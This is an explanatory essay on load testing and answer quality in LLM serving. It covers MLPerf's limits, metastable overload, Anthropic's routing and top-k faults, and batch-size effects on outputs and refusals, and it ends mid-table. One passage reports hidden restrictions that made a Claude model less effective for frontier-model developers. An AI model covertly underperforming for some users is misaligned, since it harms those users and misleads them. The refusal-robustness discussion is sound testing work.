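OpenAI's later incident reports give only indirect evidence of progress. The clearest is from July 2025, after a faulty change to another control plane. *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) lists stronger testing of high-impact control-plane changes as completed.

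The evidence on emergency access and recovery is less encouraging. In June 2025 a routine operating-system update disconnected many GPU servers, the machines that run the models, from the network. OpenAI wrote that the outage lasted longer because it had no emergency tool for restoring these connections, and that it was still planning regular recovery drills. This tool is different from the one OpenAI had promised for the API servers, which it may have built by then.

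Phased rollouts have had mixed results. On 3 February 2026 a configuration change that had passed its staging tests broke logins and ChatGPT conversations in production (OpenAI, 2026). Nine days later engineers stopped a faulty rollout partway, but it had already reached clusters handling most of ChatGPT's traffic (OpenAI, 2026). After another bad configuration change on 25 July, OpenAI (2026) listed longer testing and monitoring periods among the improvements it had made or was working on. Its first promise, made 19 months earlier, had included detecting faults before a change reached everyone.

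OpenAI also still had work to do on fault injection in 2026. On 19 July it lost one copy of a regional database during maintenance, and the remaining capacity could not carry the load. ilert's *OpenAI*, a summary by a company that sells incident-management software, lists expanded failure testing among the improvements OpenAI identified afterwards. Losing a database copy is a different failure from a control-plane failure, so OpenAI may well have run the control-plane tests it promised in 2024.

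## Load tests for AI servers, and how to predict an overload that does not end

The faults at Microsoft and OpenAI were in the software around the models. The standard load test for the servers that run the models is MLPerf Inference, a set of benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons. It measures how much traffic a server can carry at an acceptable speed, but not whether the server recovers after an overload, which needs a different test.

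### The MLPerf server scenario

MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* page defines four scenarios, each with its own pattern of requests. The server scenario is the closest to a public chatbot. A load generator sends requests at random moments but at a fixed average rate (Poisson arrivals). The requests are independent, so they sometimes clump by chance. At 100 requests a second, a tenth of a second contains ten on average, but about one in twenty of these intervals contains 16 or more.

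The server has to meet a time limit at the 99th percentile, meaning on at least 99 of every 100 requests. Language models have two limits, one on the time to the first token, when the answer starts to appear, and one on the average time for each token after that. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page gives limits of 2 seconds and 200 milliseconds for Llama 2 70B. For the larger Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons allows 6 seconds and 175 milliseconds. The score is the highest average load at which the server stays within its limits.

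A stricter limit lowers the score, even on the same machine. In the simple queue with one server and random arrivals,

99th-percentile time = ln(100) / (capacity − load) ≈ 4.6 / (capacity − load)

With a capacity of 100 requests a second and a limit of half a second, the server needs spare capacity of 9.2 requests a second, so its score is about 91. With a limit of a tenth of a second, it needs 46, so its score is 54.

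Published results show the same effect. In the April 2026 round, NVIDIA reported 1.56 million tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario, but 0.25 million in the interactive scenario, which has stricter limits. For GPT-OSS-120B the drop was smaller, from 1.10 million to 0.68 million.

The latest round, version 6.1, came out in September. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD processors led the DeepSeek-R1 server results, and that better software had made NVIDIA's systems up to 1.6 times as fast as in the previous round. A capacity measurement can therefore be out of date within months. Software updates can also reduce capacity, as Microsoft's did in July.

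The score is a poor guide to how much load an operator should accept. A server that runs at 91 percent utilisation has little spare capacity for unusual conditions, such as a minute of doubled load or the loss of some machines, and the test includes neither. At a fixed average of 100 requests a second, the total over ten seconds is nearly always between 900 and 1,100.

### Whether the test checks the answers

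MLPerf also sets accuracy targets. A Llama 3.1 405B submission, for example, must reach 99 percent of a reference version's accuracy. But accuracy and speed are measured in separate runs. Intel's instructions call for running the server scenario once for performance and once for accuracy, and AMD's steps for reproducing its April 2026 submission also use a separate mode for accuracy. Compliance tests partly make up for this separation. Dell Technologies, describing an older version of the benchmark, writes that these tests check that accuracy matches the expected values and that the server is not returning stored results.

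This is a reasonable way to stop a company from using a less accurate model to gain speed. It is less likely to catch a fault that corrupts answers only at the highest load, because nobody scores all the answers from the run that sets the record.

A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, tests AI agents, which use other software by issuing instructions known as tool calls. Version 1.0 was published in November 2026. According to NVIDIA (2026), the benchmark compares these calls with reference values during the performance run. A separate test measures whether the model can complete whole programming tasks.

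Safety behaviour is largely missing from these load tests. For DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons (2026) scores the model on exact answers to mathematics and other questions and on whether its code works. Neither score would change if the model stopped refusing dangerous requests. The MLCommons page *Better AI for Everyone* lists the organisation's safety benchmark, AILuminate, separately from the MLPerf speed tests.

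In the draft *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving*, Gaikwad (2026), an independent researcher, asks testers to disclose which safety filters are on and to measure the delay they add at 25, 50 and 75 percent of capacity. The test uses harmless requests, so it measures the delay but not whether the filters still work. If a service skipped its filter whenever the filter took too long, the test would record only a small delay. To find this fault, a tester could mix in a fixed set of requests that the service should refuse, and compare the share it refuses when idle with the share it refuses at peak load.

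### Open and closed load generators

An open load generator sends requests on a schedule, without waiting for replies. A closed one simulates a fixed number of clients, each of which waits for a reply before sending its next request. MLPerf's server scenario is open, and its single-stream scenario is closed, with one client.

The choice between a closed and an open test can decide whether the test detects a failure. Suppose a server normally replies in 10 milliseconds, but freezes for ten seconds in the middle of a 100-second test. A closed test with one client sends about 100 requests a second until the freeze, when it sends one request and waits ten seconds for the reply before continuing as before. An open test at 100 requests a second keeps sending, so about 1,000 requests arrive during the freeze. Their waits range from ten seconds for the first to almost nothing for the last. The results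 below assume that the server can answer the whole backlog as soon as it resumes.

| | Closed test, one client | Open test, 100 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | about 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Slow requests | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Average time | 11 milliseconds | about 510 milliseconds |
| 99th-percentile time | 10 milliseconds | about 9 seconds |

The server was unavailable for a tenth of the test in both cases, but a report based on the closed test would show excellent service with one outlier.

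Engineers call this error coordinated omission. The client stops sending when the server stops answering, so the test omits the requests that would have had the worst delays. Testers can avoid this by fixing the sending times in advance and keeping to them. Gaikwad requires this of an open generator, which must not let slow replies delay later requests. Measuring each delay from the scheduled time is also safer. If the generator falls behind and sends a request nine seconds late, a reply in 10 milliseconds looks fast, but a real user would have waited nine seconds.

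A test that looks open can become closed without the tester noticing. For example, NVIDIA's load tool AIPerf can combine random arrivals with a cap on the number of requests in progress. The sample output in NVIDIA's *Request Rate with Max Concurrency* guide has a target of 200 requests a second and a cap of 100. The 500 requests took two and a half minutes, an average of 3.3 a second. If the sample comes from a real run, the cap, rather than the schedule, probably determined when requests were sent almost from the start.

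Closed tests suit some traffic, such as a fixed group of programs that each need one answer before asking for the next. But they limit the overload a tester can create. With 100 clients, at most 100 requests can be waiting, so the queue cannot grow without limit as it would with public traffic. Gaikwad therefore requires open load for the test that goes beyond capacity.

This matters for MLPerf Endpoints, which seems to be moving the industry's main benchmark towards closed load. Each run varies the concurrency, meaning the number of requests in progress at once (MLCommons, 2026). In one provisional result, NVIDIA's newest system handled 1,024 requests at a time, and 90 percent of requests received a first token within 4.7 seconds. MLCommons sensibly publishes only the points that a company measured, because a smooth curve between them could hide memory overflows and sudden delays. But if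 the generator holds the number of requests in progress constant, as the published figures suggest, the results cannot show what happens when requests keep arriving faster than the server can answer them.

### How common lasting overload is

An open test can show when an overload begins, but more work is needed to predict whether it will end when the extra load does. An overload that continues after that is called a metastable failure. Huang and colleagues found that metastable failures caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. Among the public incidents they studied with a reported duration, outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and the longest lasted more than three days. Operators had to cut the load in over half of the cases.

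The label is sometimes applied loosely. Isaacs and colleagues cite OpenAI's December 2024 outage as a recent example, but the monitoring service that overloaded the control planes was still installed, so the trigger was still present.

Huang and colleagues also had inside information about a case at Twitter in which a load test caused the failure. Engineers raised the load on an important service on a busy day, and its success rate began to fall. They then reduced the load in three steps. During the second step, the load was more than 20 percent lower than shortly before the peak, but the success rate was still falling. The service recovered only after a restart. The cause was garbage collection, in which a program looks for memory it no longer needs. A longer queue of requests left more objects in memory to examine, which took processor time away from handling requests and made the queue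 even longer.

The researchers reproduced this failure on a small scale, along with two others. One was a cache that could not refill, and the other was a retry storm on a database with three copies. The database's clients waited three seconds and then retried up to four times. The researchers took away most of the main copy's processor time for a few seconds, then restored it.

| Requests per second | Processor time removed | Duration | Result |
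|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78 percent | 10 seconds | Recovered |
| 6,200 | 80 percent | 10 seconds | Did not recover |
| 6,200 | 80 percent | 9 seconds | Recovered |
| 4,200 | 80 percent | 10 seconds | Recovered |

In the run that failed, clients were soon sending about 20,000 requests a second, and the database was usefully answering about 600 a second. This continued until the run ended, several minutes after the processor time had come back. A shock one second shorter, or two percentage points smaller, caused only a brief disturbance, so a tester who tried only one shock could easily have passed the system.

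Huang and colleagues also derive a load below which no temporary shock can cause a lasting failure:

safe load = normal capacity / (largest growth in load × largest fall in capacity)

If a client retries a request up to four times, the request can arrive five times, so the load can grow by a factor of five. If garbage collection can also halve the capacity, the two factors multiply, and the safe load is a tenth of normal capacity. Most operators will run above the safe load, so they need to know how large a shock their servers can survive at the load they run.

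### Predicting it before it happens

Trying every combination of load, shock and settings on a real service would take far too long. Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, propose four methods that take increasing effort, and use the easier ones to decide where to apply the harder ones.

| Method | What it represents | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | Average behaviour of the queue and the retries | Seconds |
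| Simulation | Individual requests, time limits and retries | Minutes |
| Emulation | Real machines and network software, with pauses in place of the work | Hours |
| Stress test | The real service | Hours or more |

In one example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times. The server's queue holds up to 150 requests and rejects any beyond that.

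The mathematical model is a Markov chain, which describes a system as a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Here, a state is the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to be retried. The researchers plotted the system's most likely direction of movement from every state. From most states with a short queue, it tended to return to an empty queue. From a state with about 40 requests in the queue and 30 waiting to be retried, it tended towards a full queue and stayed there.

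They then simulated five minutes at the normal load of 5 requests a second, ten minutes at 15, and thirty more at 5. The simulated server never recovered when its queue had room for 150 requests, but it did when the queue had room for only 35. The emulation also failed to recover with the longer queue.

At 10 requests a second, the server takes 15 seconds to clear a queue of 150, but clients wait only 5 seconds. The server therefore spends its time on requests that clients have already given up on and sent again. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to clear, so the server answers every request in it before the client gives up. On an ordinary day neither queue fills up, so the two settings behave identically. An engineer might well choose the longer queue because it rejects fewer requests in a brief surge.

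The predictions are approximate. The Markov chain does not track how long each request has waited, and it becomes less accurate as retries multiply. After the surge, retries made up a 20 percent larger share of requests in the emulation than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet found out why. In the last step, they give engineers one set of conditions that should make the real service fail. The paper reports no stress test of the example server, although the researchers say that the other results have little practical value until a test on the real system confirms them.

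### Proving that a design will recover

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, try to rule out such failures by proof. They give each part of a system a number that measures how far it is from a good state. For a server, this is the number of queued requests beyond what it can handle in one step, and for the clients, the number of unanswered requests above a threshold. Each part can raise the other's number, though neither raises its own. Clients that resend requests lengthen the queue, and a server busy answering duplicates leaves new requests unanswered.

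The researchers call such a loop a metastable fault, and they prove that, in their model, a metastable failure cannot happen without one. Whether the loop leads to a failure depends on the order in which the parts do their work. In one example, a server can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30, and clients resend after four steps. After a long enough surge, the server never recovers. If it instead puts retries in a separate queue and answers new requests first, it recovers with no extra capacity.

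The researchers prove that a design is tolerant by defining an adversary, which is a set of shocks that could hit the system, and showing that the system returns to a good state after any of them. The proof covers every fault that those shocks could trigger, including undiscovered ones. They did this for a redesigned cluster manager, the software that keeps enough servers running, after an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users.

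The guarantee assumes that conditions return to normal after the shock and stay normal, so it doesn't cover demand that remains above capacity, or a defect like Microsoft's, which was still reducing capacity after the peak had passed. It also assumes that every part keeps working, which excludes permanent failures, and that when several parts act at once, the result is the same as if they had acted one after another. The proof applies to a model of the cluster manager, and the real code may differ from that model. It shows that the system will eventually recover but sets no time limit, so a recovery that took three days would satisfy it.

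### A shock-and-recovery test

This work suggests a test that an operator can run on a real system:

1. Set up an open load generator whose simulated clients have the same time limits and retry rules as real ones. Without retries, the test cannot produce a retry storm.
2. Run the system at a low load, such as 10 percent of its measured capacity, until its behaviour is steady.
3. Apply a short shock. Double the load for 30 seconds, for example, or switch off half of the servers.
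4. Remove the shock, keep the ordinary load running, and record whether the useful output returns and how long it takes.
5. Restart the system so that nothing is left over, raise the load by another 10 percent of capacity, and repeat.

The result is the highest load at which the system recovers from that shock by itself. This load can be far below the MLPerf score for the same machines.

The tester has to decide how long to wait before calling a system stuck. Even a healthy system needs time to work through its backlog:

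time to clear = requests waiting / (capacity − load)

Suppose the shock is a ten-second freeze and the capacity is 1,000 requests a second.

| Load (requests per second) | Requests waiting after the freeze | Time to clear without retries |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,000 | 10 seconds |
| 800 | 8,000 | 40 seconds |
| 900 | 9,000 | 90 seconds |
| 950 | 9,500 | 190 seconds |

If the service is still failing long after the time in the last column, something other than the original backlog is probably sustaining the overload. Caches can recover very slowly, so Huang and colleagues waited an hour in their cache experiment before counting a run as a failure. Measures other than delay are also worth recording. At the gaming platform, the failure appeared as repeated rises and falls in the number of active servers.

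Because the boundary can be as narrow as one second, the tester should vary the size and length of the shock as well as the load. Testing ten loads, five sizes and four lengths takes 200 runs, or more than eight days at an hour each. With a model that predicts the boundary, the tester can run only the tests near it. Isaacs and colleagues report that a few dozen simulations were enough to check the predictions from thousands of calculations.

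Gaikwad's draft describes most of a recovery test for language-model servers. Its load test rises in 10 percent steps up to 120 percent of estimated capacity, and a separate memory test goes to 150 percent. But neither test then lowers the load to check whether the server recovers. Adding a stage at 80 percent after the overload would test recovery. The draft expired in July 2026 and was never a standard.

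In both of the 2026 studies mentioned at the start, by Zhang and Wang and by Lu, Zhou and colleagues, researchers nevertheless put a language-model server through a surge and kept measuring afterwards. The lasting damage that Lu, Zhou and colleagues found came from the cache, so a tester has to include long conversations that return to the server, because unrelated questions would not use the cache in this way. A tester can also shock the server by changing the kind of request but not the rate, for example by sending very long documents for a few minutes.

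The test is risky on a live service, as Twitter's engineers discovered. Gaikwad advises testers to run tests beyond capacity on isolated systems and to have a recovery procedure ready before they start.

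## Claude, August 2025: a routing fault that grew from 0.8 to 16 percent of requests

In August 2025, some answers from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were worse than they should have been. Claude kept replying, whereas many users got errors or no reply during the outages at Microsoft and OpenAI. A load test that only counts and times replies would have missed the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, traces the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

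The first fault involved servers that Anthropic had set up for long inputs of up to a million tokens. From 5 August, some short requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. Anthropic did not explain why the servers did worse on short requests. At first the fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing (the assignment of requests to servers) unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, twenty times the original share. For customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, the share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

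Anthropic began installing a fix on 4 September. On 9 September, five weeks after the fault began, Anthropic published the fault's dates in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices to customers.

### Why some users had much worse service than others

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests were likely to go to the server that had answered the earlier one. Services often do this so that a server can reuse stored work from earlier in a conversation. But a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

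Suppose 10,000 users each have one conversation of 50 requests. The table compares a service that routes every request separately with one that never moves a conversation.

| Share misrouted | Misrouted requests | Each request routed separately | Fully sticky routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 percent | 4,000 | about 3,300 users, 1.2 requests each | 80 users, 50 requests each |
| 16 percent | 80,000 | nearly all 10,000 users, 8 requests each | 1,600 users, 50 requests each |

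The number of misrouted requests is the same either way. A person who gets one weak answer in 50 may not notice, or can ask again. With fully sticky routing, 80 people get consistently poor answers, even when they ask again, and the other 9,920 see nothing wrong. This split fits the "confusing and contradictory reports" that Anthropic received.

About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. This is higher than the 16 percent of requests because it counts people over the whole period, and many of them start a lot of conversations. Even with 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, someone who starts 44 conversations has about a 30 percent chance that at least one begins on a wrong server.

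### The two other faults

Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August, on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI processors. One was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text. Some people who asked a question in English may have seen Thai characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

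The other was a latent defect in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random from the most likely. Finding the most likely tokens, an operation called top-k, is slow when the probabilities are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster approximate method. Its errors were supposed to affect only the least likely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. If the dropped token had a probability of 97 percent, the software would have to choose from tokens that shared the remaining 3 percent.

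An earlier workaround had hidden the error in the approximate method. Engineers added it in December 2024, after noticing that the most likely token sometimes disappeared. They later found that rounding was one cause. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format, probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005 round to the same value, so two steps can disagree about which token is most likely. On 26 August the engineers installed a fix for the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

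That error was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it on one model, Haiku 3.5, and suspected it on two others. The company now uses an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

Of the three faults, this one has the clearest potential link to load, because the number of waiting requests affects the batch size. A test that sends one request at a time to an idle server might never produce the batch sizes that caused the error. Anthropic has not published those sizes, so it isn't clear whether the errors were more common at busy times.

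### Why the checks missed the faults

Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also check some answers by hand and release the change to a small group first (canarying). The company gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it may still pass a test. The evaluations were noisy, which made a small drop hard to distinguish from chance. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, so they looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with a routine load-balancing change.

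Evaluations that bypassed customer routing would have missed the first fault no matter how precise they were, because Sonnet 4 worked normally on the correct servers.

Google's *Canarying Releases* shows how an average can hide a fault during a small trial. If a new version fails on 20 percent of requests and receives 5 percent of the traffic, the overall error rate is only 1 percent. The errors are barely visible on a graph of the whole service but obvious when engineers plot each version separately. Every failure in Google's example produces an error code, but a poor answer from Claude produced no error code, so engineers could find it only by judging the answer.

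### How many questions a test would need

Suppose Sonnet 4 answers 80 percent of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60 percent on the wrong ones. Then

drop in average score = share misrouted × 20 points

which is 0.16 points when 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted and 3.2 points when 16 percent are. The score on n questions also varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), or 0.4/√n. A tester who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, and accepts a false alarm in 5 percent of tests, needs a drop of about 2.5 standard errors. That gives

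n ≈ (2.5 × 0.4 / drop)² = 1 / drop²

Detecting the larger drop, 3.2 percentage points, takes about 1,000 questions. Detecting the smaller one, 0.16 percentage points, takes about 390,000, even if the tester already knows the normal score exactly.

The tester can save questions by comparing two sets of answers to the same questions one by one. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that only the questions whose score changes carry information about a decline. The number needed is then

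n ≈ 2.5² × share of scores that change / drop²

Some scores change even when nothing is wrong. When the Amazon researchers ran the same small model twice in the same way, 1.3 percent of its scores changed. If misrouting adds only new wrong answers, the total share of scores that change is about 1.5 percent in the early period and 4.5 percent in the worst hour. Their method detected a 0.3-point drop using about 20,000 questions, but in their tests the model always picked its most likely token. With moderate randomness, about 20 percent of scores changed on one benchmark, which would cancel the saving.

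| Test | 0.8 percent misrouted | 16 percent misrouted |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the average with a known normal score | about 390,000 questions | about 1,000 |
| Compare answers to the same questions one by one | about 36,000 | about 275 |
| Test the long-input servers separately | 25 to 30 | 25 to 30 |

Testing the long-input servers separately is much easier because the drop there is the full 20 points, whatever share of traffic they receive. But engineers who believed that no short requests went to those servers had little reason to test them with short questions. They could have found the fault more easily by recording the length of each request and the type of server that handled it. Those records would have shown eight misplaced requests in every thousand, without anyone having to judge an answer.

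Sticky routing makes an outside test harder. Thousands of questions sent in one session may all go to the same server and count as little more than one sample of the routing. When 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, a tester needs about 375 separate sessions for a 95 percent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once.

This also limits cheaper ways of monitoring a model from outside. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts chosen so that a tiny change in the model visibly alters its output. In tests, this method cost a thirtieth as much as the next best one that needs only the output, but the prompt still has to reach the faulty server. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes querying models hourly and comparing each set of 24 samples with the next, which revealed 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Such a set would contain a misrouted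 sample only about one time in five early in the routing fault, but would contain about four in the worst hour's conditions.

### Demand and the quality of answers

Anthropic says it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load. The published facts about the routing fault are consistent with this. The fault grew because engineers changed how traffic was distributed, and the worst hour fell on the Sunday of a US holiday weekend, when demand from offices is usually low. But the statement is about deliberate reductions, so it can be true even if a defect makes answers worse at some loads, as the top-k error may have done.

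Anthropic has deliberately limited a model for reasons unrelated to demand. Fortune (2026) reported in June on hidden restrictions that made Claude Fable 5 less effective for people developing frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that the restrictions affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, and later decided to make them visible. They don't contradict the 2025 statement, which concerned demand, but they are harder to reconcile with the company's broader statement in April 2026 that "We never intentionally degrade our models."

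Demand did affect how much people could use Claude. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its infrastructure was stretched, "particularly at peak hours". Anthropic had lowered Claude Code usage limits for some subscribers during those hours. It removed that reduction when it obtained more computing power, according to its announcement *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. A lower limit is different from a worse answer, and users can see when they reach it.

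### Whether the new checks worked

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and better debugging tools. It also promised to evaluate quality continuously on its production systems, to catch faults such as the routing error. Users reported another decline in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, attributes it to three changes:

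- On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to shorten long waits.
- On 26 March, they added code to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude seemed forgetful.
- On 16 April, they told the model to keep its messages short, which made its programming worse.

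Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that these checks caught none of the three. That is slightly unfair in the first case, because internal tests had shown a small loss of intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for speed.

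The deletion bug appeared only after an idle hour, so a test that ran without a break would have missed it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard for staff to reproduce. Several weeks of testing found no problem with the instruction to be brief, but one evaluation in a broader set then showed a 3 percent drop. If that means three points on a score near 80 percent, about 1,100 questions would have been enough to detect it. The original tests probably missed the drop because they had the wrong kinds of questions, rather than too few.

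Some evidence suggests that monitoring has improved. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API and the systems running the model were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it took weeks to find the faults there. But the April postmortem does not mention the continuous evaluations, and tests sent straight to the API would have bypassed the parts of Claude Code that had changed.

One user, Stella Laurenzo, found signs of the decline without grading any answers. According to InfoQ, Laurenzo analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away.

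Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the same version as customers and that it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It also promised longer trials and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence. A longer trial would catch a bug like the deletion one only if some test sessions were left idle for an hour and then resumed.

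## How the number of simultaneous requests changes a model's answers

A language-model server can answer the same question differently depending on how many other requests it is handling, even without a bug like the top-k error in Claude. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the effect to rounding. Researchers have since tested whether the answers also become less accurate or less safe.

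### From a rounded sum to a different word

A computer can store only so many digits of a number, so it often has to round after an addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4, 4 and 4. The exact total is 1,242.

- If it adds from left to right, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. The same happens with each of the other fours, so the total is 1,230.
- If it adds the two halves separately, the first half again rounds to 1,230, but the second half is 4 + 4 = 8. Then 1,230 + 8 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

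Real processors keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of these additions, and changing their order often changes the result slightly.

Batch size affects the order in which numbers are added because a processor divides its work among many cores. With a large batch, the software can keep every core busy by giving each one complete sums to calculate. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine their partial totals. The software does not switch methods every time the batch size changes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that some changes in batch size left the output exactly the same.

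If a server receives exactly the same set of requests, it gives exactly the same answers. But users cannot see or control the other requests, so the answers seem to them to vary at random. Many engineers had blamed this variation on the unpredictable order in which cores finish their work, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that this order plays no part when a model is answering requests. In a simple check, multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one processor gave an identical result every time.

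The rounding differences are tiny and usually have no visible effect. At a temperature of zero, a setting that removes deliberate randomness, the model always picks the most likely next token. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a small rounding difference can reverse their order. Each later token depends on the text before it, so the rest of the answer may change too.

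Rounding also matters when the model picks tokens at random, because it slightly changes their probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect is significant for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible for those near 0 or 1, as when the model is nearly certain of its next token.

### One question asked 1,000 times

Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

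The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. At the next token, 992 answers began giving the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The remaining differences arose later, as more near-ties came up.

The researchers then replaced the relevant parts of the software with code that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. Engineers call such code batch-invariant, meaning that its output for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch.

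Batch invariance made the software much slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software completed 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, while the batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, or 42 after an improvement. Even the improved version had 38 percent less capacity, which could itself cause an overload at peak. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that if even one request in a batch needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower code, and throughput fell by 56 percent.

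Newer software has reduced this slowdown. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Detent* that their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the batch-invariant modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. But its speed depends on tuning it for the expected traffic. When they processed long documents with settings tuned for short chats, one model took about four times as long per token as with the right settings, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds. An operator who tuned the system for ordinary traffic could therefore lose much of its capacity when the traffic changed.

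DeepSeek built batch invariance into its latest models from the start, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead during text generation as negligible. vLLM operators have to switch it on, and the project's *Batch Invariance* page still describes it as a beta feature. *LLM-42* noted in January that operators used repeatable inference mainly for debugging and verification. Many services probably still run without batch invariance.

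### Different answers are not necessarily worse

Xin and colleagues also tested whether load affects accuracy. They gave two models 1,319 school-level maths problems at temperature zero, first with eight requests in progress at a time, then 64, and then with all the problems sent at once, which overloaded the server. With the standard software, the wording changed between loads on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B. The final answer changed on 33 and 16. The published accuracy figures correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

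| Load | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 requests at a time | 1,236 | 1,249 |
| 64 requests at a time | 1,239 | 1,252 |
| All 1,319 at once | 1,240 | 1,248 |

The totals differ by at most four, so the changes for better and for worse nearly cancelled out. Chance could still hide a real drop in accuracy of up to about one percentage point, but the results show no sign that the model does worse at maths when the server is busier.

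If a model is almost equally likely to refuse a dangerous request or answer it, a tiny rounding difference could change which it does, and that matters more than whether it writes "eggs" or "butter".

### Kadadekar's study of refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, May 2026) reports the most direct test of whether the number of simultaneous requests changes a model's answers. The study has four parts, all run at temperature zero.

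| Part | What Kadadekar varied | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Initial test, three models | Mainly batch size (from 1 to 32) and the neighbouring requests | 31,410 |
| Wider test, 15 models | Batch size | 127,224 |
| Neighbour test | The other requests in a batch of eight | 14,250 |
| Software test, three models | Standard or batch-invariant code | 110 |

The safety prompts included harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into answering them, and questions designed to reveal bias. Kadadekar compared them with capability questions, which tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Without this comparison, a change in refusals might only mean that all of the model's answers vary.

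In the initial test, the safety label (for example, "refused" or "complied") changed with the serving conditions in 0.51 percent of cases, and the capability label in 0.14 percent. In a smaller repeat, with 7,257 samples on prompts chosen to be more sensitive, the rates were 1.68 and 0.42 percent. Batching seemed to change safety behaviour three or four times as often as capability.

But an automatic scorer had assigned the labels. When Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as failing to recognise a reworded refusal. Correcting for this reduced the estimated rate to about 0.16 percent, close to the uncorrected capability rate. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from the scoring, since refusals take many forms and are harder to score automatically than multiple-choice answers.

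The wider test found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than capability labels; they changed 0.94 times as often. The rate for safety labels ranged from zero to 2.39 percent across models, and a model's safety training method did not predict it. The best predictor was how often the model's text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a label can change only if the text does. Comparing texts is still useful, because it takes little work and shows which models need closer testing.

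The direction of the changes was also inconsistent.

| Part | Changes to a less safe answer | Changes to a safer answer |
|---|---|---|
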